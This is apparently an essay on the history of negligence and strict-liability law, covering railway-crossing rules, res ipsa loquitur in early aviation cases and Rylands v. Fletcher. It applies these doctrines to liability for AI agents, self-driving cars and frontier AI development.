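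This rule was better than the one about stopping for horses because it tied speed to what the driver could see, rather than setting a particular speed. A motorist with stronger lamps could go faster without asking a court to change the law. Most American courts adopted it.

The rule that a driver must be able to stop within the distance he can see worked badly when that distance was a poor guide to how careful he had been. Nixon cites exceptions for bad weather and for obstacles that no driver would have expected, and some courts abandoned the rule and sent every case to the jury. In *Kleist v. Cohodas* (1928), Wisconsin's highest court declined to repudiate the rule and said it felt "still bound to follow" it. Meanwhile, several legislatures revived the rule by requiring motorists to drive slowly enough to stop within the "assured clear distance ahead". Nixon thought the rule might regain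 its old standing.

Statutes did not always make a rule firmer. Many states gave the right of way at intersections to the car coming from the right. Courts held that its driver still had to take care, that the driver on the left could assume the other was keeping to the speed limit, and that the rule did not apply if the driver on the left had not known of a hidden crossing. In most cases the right of way became one more thing for the jury to consider. A New York court called the statute a principal cause of the confusion about who should go first.

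### Stop, look and listen

The railway-crossing rule began with horse-drawn traffic. In *Pennsylvania Railroad v. Beale* (1873), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered the death of a man at a dangerous crossing he knew well, and said he would have been safe if he had stopped. In another decision that year, the Pennsylvania judges went further and said that a traveller who could not see the track, and who feared his horses might bolt, should get down and lead them by the head until he was sure it was safe to cross.

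Pennsylvania's judges applied the rule to cars without relaxing it. In *Earle v. Philadelphia Reading*, where a chauffeur had stopped with his front wheels already over the rail, they said they had "invariably enforced" the rule since 1873. In *Benner v. Philadelphia Reading Railway*, they called it "absolute and unbending". Other courts had required people driving horses only to look and listen, but Nixon found that some of these courts also required motorists to stop.

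The US Supreme Court took up the question in 1927. At the time, federal courts could follow their own view of the common law in such cases, though state courts did not have to follow it. Nathan Goodman had been driving a truck in daylight towards a crossing he knew. A railway building 243 feet up the line blocked his view until he was about twenty feet from the first rail. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour. The train that killed him was travelling at least sixty miles an hour, or 88 feet a second. His widow won at trial and in the court of appeals.

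In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a man who goes onto a railway track knows that he "must stop for the train, not the train stop for him". Holmes said that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle, though usually he need only stop and look. He accepted that juries normally decide what care was due, but wrote that when a standard of conduct is clear, "it should be laid down once for all by the Courts".

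The *Goodman* rule lasted less than seven years. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, drove his truck up to a four-track crossing where boxcars on the nearest siding hid the main line to the north. He stopped, looked, and listened, but heard neither bell nor whistle. He drove on, still listening, and a passenger train hit him at twenty-five to thirty miles an hour. The trial judge directed a verdict for the railway, and the court of appeals affirmed, relying on *Goodman*.

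Justice Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in *Pokora v. Wabash* (1934) sent the case back for a jury to decide. Cardozo first noted that only eight feet separated the siding from the main line, and that both the boxcars and the locomotive overhung their rails. Pokora sat perhaps five feet behind the front of his truck, so by the time he could see past the boxcars, the truck may already have been in the path of a train. The railway argued that from slightly further back he could have seen 130 feet of the main line. Cardozo answered that this would not have helped him if the train had been 150 feet away.

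That left Holmes's requirement that the driver get out of the vehicle. Cardozo observed that drivers hardly ever did this and that it was often useless. A train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so it could arrive while the driver was walking back to his seat. Getting out could also be dangerous, because if Pokora had left his truck on the siding, someone might have shunted the boxcars into it. If he had left it at the kerb, whatever he saw would have been out of date by the time he walked back.

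Cardozo concluded that judges should be wary of turning "standards of behavior" into rules of law. He thought courts could declare such standards but should take them from what people ordinarily do. Caution mattered most, in his view, where there was "no background of experience" from which a standard could have emerged. He did not say that *Goodman* had reached the wrong result. Goodman could plainly have seen the train over the last eighteen feet, and he had failed to look. The remark in *Goodman* about getting out was dictum, and the Court now limited it.

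The idea of getting out to look had some basis in experience with wagons, where it made much more sense than with trucks. A man leading his horses by the head could watch the track while he crossed, but a truck driver who got out to look had to turn his back on it, climb in and set off again. In *Calhoun v. Pennsylvania Railroad* in 1909, Pennsylvania's judges were still telling drivers to get out and go forward if they could not see from the vehicle. Holmes did not mention such cases, so they may not have influenced him.

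Cardozo left open whether a motorist always had to stop, and Nixon warned against reading *Pokora* as an attack on fixed rules in general. Even so, courts were moving away from fixed rules at crossings. Many states made it a crime not to stop, but most of those statutes said expressly that they did not affect civil liability. In a later Wisconsin case, *Pargeter v. Chicago*, the railway relied on a statute resembling the Pennsylvania rule, but the court held that the trial judge was wrong to find the motorist negligent as a matter of law.

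Courts retreated from fixed rules only partly because vehicles changed. Nixon saw the retreat as one of several ways judges were softening contributory negligence, which barred a careless plaintiff from recovering damages. A Baltimore judge told of juries that ignored the bar and reduced the plaintiff's damages instead. Some of the rules might have lasted longer if breaking them had cost the plaintiff less.

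### A fixed rule for an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent prepares repeat prescriptions for a pharmacy, and a pharmacist approves each one. The agent gets a dose wrong, the pharmacist misses the error, and the patient is badly hurt and sues the developer. The court rules that a developer has taken reasonable care, as a matter of law, if a qualified person approves every prescription before it goes out.

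If the agent prepares sixty prescriptions in an eight-hour day, the pharmacist has eight minutes to check each one, and the rule looks sensible. If a later version prepares 3,000 a day, the same pharmacist has less than ten seconds for each and can do little more than click "approve." When another patient is hurt, the developer still wins without a jury because she approved the prescription. The developer also has little legal reason to pay for a better safeguard, such as a separate program that blocks abnormal doses.

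Courts would probably add exceptions, as they did at intersections. The approval would count only if the pharmacist had enough time, then only if she had also seen the patient's records, then only if the agent had also pointed out anything unusual. Each exception would be reasonable, but after a few of them the jury would again be deciding whether the developer had been careful.

A court could instead require approval every time, so that a developer was negligent whenever its agent acted without it. That would create the same problem the Arkansas motorist faced. If automatic checks eventually caught more errors than a tired pharmacist, a developer that relied on them would be negligent even though its method was safer.

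The headlight rule suggests a more durable approach. A court could hold that an agent must not issue prescriptions faster than a person or another system can properly check them. Like the Wisconsin rule, this would let agents work faster as checking improved. It would still need exceptions, such as for errors that no check could have found, and people would argue about what counts as a proper check.

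Developers would gain more from a rule about their own conduct than from one about their users'. Nearly every state now reduces a careless plaintiff's damages rather than barring the claim. A rule that users must double-check a chatbot's answers would therefore usually spare a developer only part of the damages, whereas a rule that approval always satisfies the developer's duty of care would spare it all of them.

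The best argument for fixed rules is that people need to know their duty before they act. This matters more to an AI developer than it did to Goodman, because a developer may sell the same agent to a thousand pharmacies, and two juries could reach opposite verdicts on the same design. Learned Hand's formula helps little when nobody knows the probability of an accident. A developer that cannot tell what the law requires may withhold a useful product, or release it and risk being found liable.

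But fixed rules gave drivers less certainty than they seemed to. A motorist of the 1930s who learned the right-of-way rule also needed to know its exceptions, and he could not know which ones a court would add after his accident. A clear rule can also be based on a bad forecast. Calo's *Commuting to Mars* makes that objection to a proposed liability scheme for driverless cars, which it says "is certain; the future is not".

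A court could give developers some guidance without promising that any one precaution will always be enough. The Wisconsin judges called their headlight rule "the minimum degree of care" and added that driving even at the speed it allowed would sometimes be reckless. Nixon noted that some states let juries treat a breach of a traffic statute only as evidence of negligence. If courts treated the omission of human approval the same way, developers would know that they had to justify it to a jury, and those with better automatic checks would have a chance to do so.

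## Res ipsa loquitur: inferring carelessness from the accident itself

Whether the standard is reasonable care or a fixed rule, an injured person normally has to show what the defendant did wrong. Joseph Byrne had no way to do this when he sued Abel Boadle, who owned a flour shop in Liverpool, for £700. On 18 July 1863, Byrne was walking past the shop when a barrel of flour fell from the upstairs storeroom onto his shoulder. He lost consciousness and was lame for the rest of his life. A witness had seen the barrel hit him, but nobody could say why it had fallen. *The Law of Falling Objects* (Webb 2007) reconstructs these events from law reports and newspapers.

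The trial judge dismissed the claim because there was no evidence of negligence, but the Court of Exchequer unanimously disagreed. Chief Baron Pollock, its senior judge, said there were cases "of which it may be said res ipsa loquitur" ("the thing speaks for itself"), and that this seemed to be one of them. Webb regards the phrase as an ornament from Pollock's classical education, but lawyers made it the name of a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened.

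To use the rule, a plaintiff must show that such an accident ordinarily happens only when someone has been negligent, that the defendant controlled its cause, and that the plaintiff's own actions did not cause it. Byrne met all three conditions because barrels seldom fall out of storerooms when people handle them carefully, Boadle's men were handling this one, and Byrne was only walking past. *Negligence—Res Ipsa Loquitur—Aviation*, a law review note from the 1930s, adds that the defendant must be better placed than the plaintiff to explain the accident.

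### From coaches to barrels and back to trains

Judges were inferring carelessness from accidents that injured passengers long before the inference had a name. Fenston's *Res Ipsa Loquitur in Aviation* (1953) traces it to *Christie v. Griggs* (1809), in which a stagecoach's axle snapped and injured a passenger. The chief justice who tried the case said the owner had to show that the coach was sound and the driver skilful. In *Carpue v. London and Brighton Railway* (1844), a train left the rails. The company managed both the train and the track, so the jury could presume the company had been careless unless it explained the accident.

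Carriers owed their passengers a high degree of care, and judges were at first unwilling to infer carelessness from an accident when the victim was a stranger. In *Hammack v. White* (1862), a man was trying out a newly bought horse when it bolted onto the pavement and killed a passer-by. The claim failed because there was no positive evidence that he had ridden badly. Byrne was also a stranger, but he won the following year. Webb points out that most of the precedents cited in Byrne's case concerned carriers. The judges applied a rule developed for coaches and trains to a shopkeeper.

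Webb sees this as evidence against the theory that judges of the period shielded business from liability. It is some evidence, but we can infer little from a ruling against one flour dealer about how the same judges felt about railways.

Courts usually quote Chief Justice Erle's statement of the rule in *Scott v. London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), a case in which bags of sugar fell on a customs officer. If the defendant manages the thing that caused the injury, and the accident "in the ordinary course of things does not happen" when the people in charge take proper care, the accident is reasonable evidence of negligence unless the defendant explains it. Erle and one colleague thought the customs officer did not have enough evidence, but the other judges outvoted them.

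The collision of two trains belonging to the same company became the textbook example. The passenger does not have to prove whether a signalman fell asleep or a brake failed, since almost any explanation points to the company. Courts also applied the rule to parked cars that rolled away. McBratney, in *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, thinks they did not need it, because a jury can draw the obvious inference that the driver did not set the brake. Michigan's courts rejected the doctrine by name and still allowed the inference in a runaway-car case. Lord Shaw, a British law lord, remarked in 1923 that lawyers took the phrase for a principle only because it was in Latin.

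### What happens if the defendant says nothing

Courts agree more about when the rule applies than about what it does. Webb distinguishes three views.

| Effect of the rule | If the defendant offers no evidence | If the evidence on both sides is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inference | The jury may find negligence but need not | The defendant wins |
| Rebuttable presumption | The jury must find negligence | The defendant wins |
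| Shift in the burden of proof | The jury must find negligence | The plaintiff wins |

Most American states treat the rule as a permitted inference, and some as a rebuttable presumption. Few courts have shifted the burden of proof to the defendant, although *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which recommends the doctrine for AI cases, describes it as doing so. English law also treats it as an inference, according to *Res ipsa loquitur still speaks* (Williams 2009). Canada's Supreme Court seemed to abandon the doctrine in 1998, but Canadian judges kept inferring carelessness from unexplained accidents.

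Williams notes that in practice a litigant may hardly see the difference between an inference of carelessness and a shift in the burden of proof. Either way, a defendant with no explanation is likely to lose, and one with a good explanation is likely to win. The difference matters when the defendant shows that it took sensible precautions but cannot say what went wrong. AI developers could often be in that position.

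### Aircraft before anyone knew how often they crashed

Aircraft were a hard test for the rule because, in the 1920s, nobody could confidently say that taking care ordinarily prevented crashes. The disputed cases mostly concerned people on board. Some states made owners strictly liable to people on the ground.

Walter Wilson was a paying passenger on a scheduled flight from Boston to New York in June 1929. A few seconds after take-off, one of the three engines died, and the plane dived into the water. Wilson survived and sued for his clothes and belongings. The pilot testified that he had tested every engine before leaving. The trial judge believed him but ruled that the airline had not explained why the engine failed.

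In *Wilson v. Colonial Air Transport, Inc.* (1932), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided for the airline. One reason was doubt about control, because the evidence did not show whether the inspectors who had checked the plane worked for the airline. The court also said there was "at present no common knowledge" of how airlines ran, inspected and repaired their aircraft. Judges knew enough about stagecoaches and trolley cars to recognise when an accident suggested carelessness, but they did not yet know enough about aircraft to do the same.

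The Arkansas Supreme Court was more openly sympathetic to the new industry. Glen Herndon died with everyone else aboard a private plane that crashed on its way to St Louis. His widow sued the estates of the plane's owner and the owner's son, alleging that the son, who was flying, was unskilled. In *Herndon v. Gregory* (1935), the court dismissed her claim by four votes to three because the crash was as consistent with an unavoidable accident as with negligence. It quoted a textbook that said aviation was still in its "formative stage" and that carriers should not have to bear all the losses this caused.

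Several courts had already allowed the inference in aircraft cases, and the Arkansas judges had to distinguish five of them. In each, some fact beyond the accident itself had suggested carelessness. In one, somebody had started an engine without blocking the wheels. Two involved landing at an unsafe speed or place, and the others involved a collision with another plane and a crash into a tree. *Negligence—Res Ipsa Loquitur—Aviation* argued that this distinction explained most of the decisions and was fair to plaintiffs, who could usually find such a fact. But the requirement denied the inference to the people who most needed it, such as Herndon's widow, who could not find such a fact because everyone who might have known one was dead.

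*Cohn v. United Air Lines Transport Corporation* (1937) was a weak case for applying the rule. Hanley Cohn, a pilot for another airline, had joined a test flight near Cheyenne, Wyoming, that killed all four men aboard. The federal trial judge listed fog, air pockets and stalled engines among the possible causes. He also relied on government publications from 1935 that attributed only a small percentage of accidents to carelessness. He thought the doctrine might apply "in the not too distant future", but that for now courts should not "discourage the pioneer" with heavy damages.

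A court could refuse to infer carelessness even from a mid-air collision if the defendant had not had complete control of the planes. In *Parker v. Granger* (1935), two planes collided during the filming of a parachute jump, killing all ten people aboard. The California courts refused the inference against the companies that had supplied the planes and pilots, because the film's director and his assistant had been sitting at second sets of controls.

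### The change of mind

In 1937, the year of *Cohn*, the English judge in *Fosbroke-Hobbes v. Airwork* rejected the argument that aircraft were too new for res ipsa loquitur, observing that they now arrived and departed as regularly as express trains. Railways had been just as great an innovation, and by 1844 courts were applying to them the rule they had made for stagecoaches.

A federal judge in Washington, D.C., quoted this reasoning in *Smith v. Pennsylvania Central Airlines Corporation* (1948). An airliner flying from Pittsburgh to Washington had hit a mountain in West Virginia, and the airline asked him to strike the parts of the complaints that relied on res ipsa loquitur. No reported West Virginia decision had settled the point, so he had to predict that state's law. He allowed the inference. The airline argued that the government's investigation gave both sides the same information.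 He replied that the government also investigated train wrecks, and that no one considered this a reason to refuse the inference in those cases.

The Washington judge was less convincing about the earlier refusals. He said that, with one possible exception, they had concerned private planes or test flights. But Wilson had bought a ticket for a scheduled flight, although the ticket called the airline a "private carrier" and the Massachusetts judges treated it as one. The Washington judge also cited no accident rates, relying instead on the regular timetables, the number of passengers and the similarity to railways. In the 1930s, *Negligence—Res Ipsa Loquitur—Aviation* had criticized courts for a similar approach, comparing planes with trains without considering the differences.

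In *Becker v. American Airlines, Inc* (1961), a federal trial judge in New York called the doctrine "firmly accepted" there. The case concerned a Lockheed Electra that crashed in February 1959, eleven days after its first commercial flight. It had flown for about 270 hours, including tests. The judge held that the aircraft was no longer experimental and that experience with aviation in general was enough to support the inference of carelessness, despite the lack of experience with this type of aircraft.

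He also took a generous view of control. The altimeters, which measure height, had left their maker sealed and stayed sealed until they were recovered from the East River. He allowed the inference of carelessness over them against all three companies that had controlled them in turn: the maker, Lockheed and the airline.

Other courts took longer to accept the inference. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several southern states, refused it in *Morrison v. LeTourneau Co* (1943) but accepted it in *Higginbotham v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1977), after a helicopter crash in the Gulf of Mexico killed the pilot and three passengers. The majority cited improvements in design, pilot training and ground control. Judge Gee, dissenting on this point, objected that the majority was overruling longstanding law and that plaintiffs should have to show that the particular crash would not ordinarily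 have happened without negligence.

Whether courts would infer carelessness still depended on the kind of accident. Two years earlier, in *Kelly v. American Airlines, Inc* (1975), the same court had noted that in the great majority of decisions, courts refused to do so when turbulence had injured a passenger. Turbulence can jolt a plane severely even when the crew flies carefully.

The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, went furthest in *George v. Eagle Air Services Ltd* (2009). Hughes Williams, an aircraft mechanic in St Lucia, died in one of his employer's planes in 1990. The company kept the official accident report out of evidence and offered no explanation of its own. Williams's partner, Felicia George, told the trial judge that the pilot must have been negligent "because I had a dead body back". She lost at trial and on appeal,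 but the Privy Council found for her. It said that aircraft "do not usually crash" and that an operator could reasonably be expected to find out why one had. The commentator Williams welcomed the decision, but an article in the New Law Journal complained that it seemed to extend the doctrine without detailed analysis.

Fenston had objected to the whole development in 1953. He cited research on pilots who fell into a stupor while watching lighted instruments, or who felt that a level plane was tilting and "corrected" it. Such a pilot could make a fatal mistake without being careless. If courts wanted to compensate every victim, he argued, they should impose absolute liability openly.

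### How much a crash proves

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what these judges were disagreeing about. Let c be the share of trips on which someone is careless, p₁ the chance of a crash on a careless trip, and p₀ the chance on a careful one. The probability that someone was careless, given that there was a crash, is

(c × p₁) ÷ [(c × p₁) + ((1 − c) × p₀)].

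Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of trips are careless, and that crashes happen on one in a thousand careful trips and five in a thousand careless ones. In 10,000 trips, the 1,000 careless ones produce five crashes and the 9,000 careful ones produce nine. Only five of the fourteen crashes, or 36%, involve carelessness. A plaintiff who has to show that negligence is more likely than not should therefore lose if the crash is his only evidence.

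Now suppose that crashes happen on one in a million careful trips and a hundred in a million careless ones. If one million of every ten million trips are careless, those trips produce a hundred crashes, and the nine million careful trips produce nine. The probability that a crash came from a careless trip is now about 92%.

| Careless trips | Crashes per million with care | Crashes per million without care | Probability that a crash involved carelessness |
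|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 36% |
| 10% | 1 | 100 | 92% |
| 10% | 1 | 5 | 36% |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 50% |

As the third row shows, the Privy Council's remark that aircraft do not usually crash supports an inference of negligence only if carelessness makes a crash much more likely. When 10% of trips are careless, carelessness has to make a crash more than nine times as likely before negligence becomes the more likely explanation. In the last row, the industry has become more careful, which weakens the inference even though carelessness is as dangerous as before.

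The judge in *Cohn* therefore sought the right kind of evidence when he asked how many accidents came from carelessness, though his figures covered only accidents whose causes investigators had found. But he and the Massachusetts court also said that the rule did not apply if there was any other reasonable explanation, which is a stricter test than "more likely than not". Even if carelessness causes 92% of crashes, one in twelve happens despite proper care. The courts disagreed partly about how sure they had to be, which better safety records could not settle.

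The formula also doesn't show who was careless. If a crash was 92% likely to involve carelessness, and an airline, a manufacturer and a parts maker were equally likely to be responsible, the probability for each would be about 31%. This is why control matters, and why extending the inference to several companies, as in *Becker*, needs another justification, the best being that the companies are more likely than the victims' families to be able to find out what happened.

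### A car accused of careless driving

In December 2017 a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was travelling at twelve miles an hour in San Francisco. It began to move into the lane on its left, but moved back when a minivan ahead slowed down and closed the gap. Oscar Nilsson, who was riding his motorcycle between the lanes at about seventeen miles an hour, had accelerated into the space the car was leaving. The car hit him, and he fell and injured his shoulder.

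The police blamed Nilsson for passing on the right when it was unsafe. He sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven "in such a negligent manner that it veered into an adjacent lane". Casey (*Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, 2019) believes *Nilsson v. General Motors* was the first suit to accuse a robot of negligence. The parties settled in 2018, so no court decided whether a car can drive negligently.

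Casey thinks the old doctrine can handle such accidents. Just as Byrne did not have to see inside the storeroom, an injured motorcyclist should not have to find a faulty line of code. A self-driving car records what its cameras, radar and other sensors detect. If the record shows that a person behaved carelessly, the case is usually straightforward. Otherwise, Casey would have the court infer that the machine was at fault and leave the manufacturer to produce evidence to the contrary. By September 2018, California had received reports of 86 collisions involving cars in autonomous mode, and Casey counts only two in which the system was to blame.

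These records can settle arguments about what happened. Joshua Brown died in 2016 when his Tesla, with its driver-assistance system on, hit a truck. The truck driver's account implied that Brown had been doing more than 85 miles an hour, but the car's data put the speed at 74. The data also showed that Brown had held the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute period in which he should have been holding it.

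But a car's swerve does not prove that its developer was careless. When a human driver swerves into a motorcyclist for no good reason, the swerve is itself the careless act, but a self-driving car might do the same even after its developer took every reasonable precaution. Casey's inference works best if courts judge the car's driving as they would a person's and hold the company liable for it, as Nilsson proposed. If courts instead ask whether the developer took care, they also need to know how often carefully developed cars make the same mistake. The 86 collisions cannot show that rate. As Casey acknowledges, nobody formally applied res ipsa loquitur to any of them, and the manufacturers filed the reports.

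A claim that the product was defective avoids part of this difficulty. American courts have long used the doctrine against manufacturers, including the bottler of an exploding Coca-Cola bottle in *Escola* (1944). In the modern version, the plaintiff shows that this kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars as the most prominent example involving automated features.

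### Presuming that the system went wrong

*Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (Hiller and Sewell, 2025) proposes that courts presume a malfunction when someone has used an opaque, advanced AI system to make a consequential decision about a person. This would help claimants more than an inference would. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption by explaining the decision. Hiller and Sewell apply the idea to discrimination claims, including a current case about hiring.

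Suppose an employer's system rejects a qualified applicant and nobody will say why. Under res ipsa loquitur, she would need some reason to think that such rejections ordinarily result from negligence, and she is unlikely to have one. Hiller and Sewell's proposal would drop that requirement. It would be enough that the system is opaque and the decision is important to make the vendor answer.

This makes sense if the vendor can explain the decision but is withholding the explanation. It is harder to defend if the system is too complex for even the vendor to explain the decision. The vendor would then lose however carefully it had tested the system, which would come close to strict liability. Courts could reduce that risk by accepting good evidence of testing, such as results showing that the system treated similar applicants alike, instead of an explanation of the particular decision.

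With medical AI, a different worry is that neither the patient nor the hospital could be sure before trial who would win. If a diagnostic system recommends the wrong treatment and a junior doctor follows it, the doctor may have acted reasonably, since the system usually performs as well as a specialist, and the patient cannot discover what went wrong inside it. A judge could infer negligence from the mistake, but would have a good deal of discretion over whether it was strange enough to call for an explanation and whether the hospital's explanation was good enough. A patient with a bizarre injury might well succeed, while one whose cancer the system missed, as human specialists sometimes do, might not.

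### Failures that outlast a model

The control requirement will exclude some AI accidents. A model that customers can use but not alter resembles the sealed altimeter in *Becker*. If others have retrained it or connected it to tools its developer never saw, it is more like the film planes with two sets of controls.

A harder problem is that developers may replace a model within months, before anyone has learned how often it fails. *Becker* is of some help, because the judge relied on experience with aviation in general, not with the Electra. This made sense because the Electra did much the same job as other airliners and presumably failed for many of the same reasons. Experience with earlier AI models may be less useful, since a new model may fail in ways that its predecessor did not.

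The inference can still work when accident rates change, however, if the ratio between the rates with and without proper care stays fairly stable. Suppose the pharmacy's prescription agent issues a tenfold overdose once in a million prescriptions when a separate program blocks abnormal doses, and 100 times in a million without one. If 10% of developers leave the program out and every developer's agent issues the same number of prescriptions, the probability that a given overdose came from an agent without the program is about 92%. If the next model makes half as many errors, both rates fall by half and the probability stays the same.

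Failures like this are the best candidates for res ipsa loquitur because a known precaution outside the model prevents most of them. Another example would be an agent that sends one patient's records to another when a simple identity check would have stopped it. A system's failure to spot a faint tumour on a scan is a poor candidate because, like turbulence and unlike two trains on the same track, it doesn't by itself suggest carelessness. Careful developers' systems will miss some tumours too, and the difference between careful and careless developers may change with every release.

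Better models can weaken the inference even in the prescription case. Suppose a later model issues only five overdoses in a million without the blocking program, and still one in a million with it. If an overdose occurs, the probability that the program was missing is only 36%. The patient would need other evidence, such as the developer's records of which safeguards it had installed.

If a developer has kept the version of its software that failed, along with its settings and the data it was working from, an expert can also run it thousands of times on the same input and compare it with other developers' systems. Judges in the 1930s had no such option with a wrecked plane. These tests could provide usable error rates without waiting decades for accidents to accumulate. If the developer deleted this material after learning of an injury, a court could reasonably treat the developer like the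 airline in *George*, which lost because it offered no explanation.

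## Strict liability for dangerous activities: why trains and cars escaped it

Res ipsa loquitur helps a victim who cannot explain an accident, but a defendant that proves it took care still wins. Under strict liability, that defendant would have to pay anyway. The leading English case on strict liability concerned a reservoir, and judges soon had to decide whether its rule also covered steam engines and cars.

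John Rylands, who owned a mill in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir in 1860. They found disused mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but in 1866 Justice Colin Blackburn held that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must "keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), although Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

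People had good reason to fear reservoirs. In 1852 a badly designed dam at Holmfirth in Yorkshire collapsed and killed seventy-eight people. In 1864 another dam failed and flooded Sheffield to a depth of almost three metres, killing at least 238. After Holmfirth, Parliament would authorise a new reservoir only if its builder agreed to compensate the victims of any breach. Rylands had built on private land and needed no Act of Parliament, so this condition did not apply to him, but the decision gave his neighbour much the same protection. The legal historian Brian Simpson thought the disasters had influenced the judges, which is plausible, though the judges did not mention them as a reason.

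American courts were less receptive to *Rylands*. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and landed on a neighbour's property. New York's highest court refused to follow *Rylands*, reasoning that people who want factories, dams and railways must put up with some accidental damage.

### Sparks from the railway

Blackburn applied his rule to a railway almost immediately. Sparks from an engine had burned down a haystack, and he held the company liable without proof of negligence. But that company was unusual because it ran steam engines without Parliament's authority.

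Nearly every railway ran under an Act of Parliament, which protected it from strict liability. In *Vaughan v. Taff Vale Railway* (1860), sparks had set fire to a wood beside the line. The court held that if Parliament had authorised the engines and the company had taken every precaution, the company did not have to pay for the damage the engines still caused. *Rylands* left this exception in place, so a landowner whose crops burned generally had to prove negligence.

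The reservoir companies also operated under Acts of Parliament, but Parliament had made them accept liability in return. The railway Acts had no such condition, and judges read the omission as protecting the railways from strict liability. Parliament partly corrected this with the Railway Fires Act of 1905, which made railways pay up to £100 for fire damage to crops and farmland without proof of negligence. Some American legislatures had acted much earlier. Massachusetts made railways strictly liable for fires in 1840, and the US Supreme Court upheld a similar Missouri statute in 1897.

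These statutes did not help people hit by trains. Blackburn himself had said that *Rylands* did not cover ordinary traffic, because people who use a road, or own property next to it, accept the risks that remain when everyone travels carefully.

### The traction engine and the motor bus

Steam engines also pulled heavy loads on roads. In an 1861 case, the noise and appearance of one frightened a team of horses, which threw a coachman from his seat. Nobody could show that the owner might have built or driven the engine differently. Chief Justice Erle told the jury that the owner's knowledge of the danger was enough to make him liable, since he had no right to profit "at the expense of the security of the public".

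*Powell v. Fall* (1880) confirmed that such owners were strictly liable. Sparks from a traction engine on the highway had burned a farmer's hay. The engine's owner had not been negligent, but the statutes on road locomotives had preserved the public's right to sue, so he could not use the railways' defence. Lord Bramwell thought the result was fair as well as lawful. He reasoned that the owner could afford to pay if the machine earned enough to cover the damage it did, and that otherwise the machine was doing more harm than good and "ought to be suppressed".

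Bramwell had already answered the argument that useful machines deserve special treatment. An activity is worthwhile, he said, only if a person who received all its benefits and suffered all its losses would come out ahead. A worthwhile activity therefore produces enough to compensate the losers when the gains and losses fall on different people.

Lawyers expected the same rule to cover motor cars. In *Wing v. London General Omnibus*, reported in 1909, the passenger in the skidding omnibus alleged careless driving, but she also argued that a motor omnibus was a dangerous machine and that putting one on a greasy road was a nuisance. The jury agreed with her, but the trial judge overrode its finding and the Court of Appeal supported him. Strict liability could apply to an improper use of the highway, but one of the judges observed that "all vehicles have their defects". Motor buses skidded,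 but they had better brakes than horse buses and no horses to take fright. The court said it was not its job to decide which kind was safer.

Blackburn's reasoning could explain why the farmer in *Powell* won and the passenger in *Wing* lost, since she had chosen to travel. It is a poor explanation of why English courts later required pedestrians to prove negligence as well. In 1923 the courts also rejected strict liability for breaching vehicle safety regulations, in a case where a truck's axle broke and its loose wheel damaged another vehicle. The truck did not comply with the regulations, but its owners had just had a competent firm overhaul it. The court held that the regulations created a duty to the public, enforceable by a fine, and gave the other vehicle's owner no right to sue.

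American plaintiffs' lawyers compared cars to dangerous animals. The keeper of a dog known to bite was strictly liable for its bites, and the lawyers wanted the same rule for cars. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), which Nixon cites as typical, a Georgia court rejected the comparison. It reasoned that a car is harmless until somebody drives it, so the danger lies in the driver.

### Aircraft and the people underneath them

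Legislators in the 1920s treated flying as more dangerous than driving. The Uniform Aeronautics Act of 1922, a model statute that about twenty American states adopted, made an aircraft's owner strictly liable for injuries to people and property on the ground. Those people had not chosen to fly and could do little to protect themselves.

Most of the states later went back to negligence. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a plane had run out of fuel and crash-landed on a man's property. The Washington Supreme Court reasoned that flying was now common and that careful owners and pilots could prevent most such accidents, so it saw no reason to treat aircraft differently from cars. Britain has kept strict liability since the Air Navigation Act of 1920, which stopped landowners from suing over ordinary flights above their land but let them recover for damage on the ground without proving negligence.

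People on the ground were as helpless against falling aircraft in 1987 as in 1922. But aircraft had become safer and more familiar, and that was enough for most American states to abandon strict liability for ground damage.

### What counts as abnormally dangerous

American courts now ask whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous". They often take the test from the Restatements, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the Third Restatement (2010), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The Second Restatement (1977) treats common usage as one of six factors, which also include the activity's location and its value to the community.

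Blasting with dynamite is the standard example of an activity subject to strict liability, since rock can fly further than even a careful blaster expects. Shipping a dangerous chemical may not qualify. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), thousands of gallons of a toxic, flammable liquid leaked from a tank car in a yard near Chicago, and the railway that had to pay for the clean-up sued the shipper. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because the liquid's toxicity had not caused the leak and care in maintaining and handling the tank car could have prevented it.

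Driving fails the second condition no matter how many people it kills. One justification for this condition is that drivers expose one another to roughly the same risk, and another is that almost everyone benefits from cars. Neither has much to do with safety, so an activity can leave the class because more people have taken it up, even if it remains just as dangerous.

### Whether reasonable care makes AI safe enough

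In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, like blasting or keeping a pet tiger. Researchers do not yet know how to make these systems behave reliably as intended. A developer could follow every established practice and still release a model that helped someone shut down a city's power grid. Weil thinks the developer would probably owe nothing under negligence law. If it had to pay regardless of fault, it might delay the release until safeguards improved.

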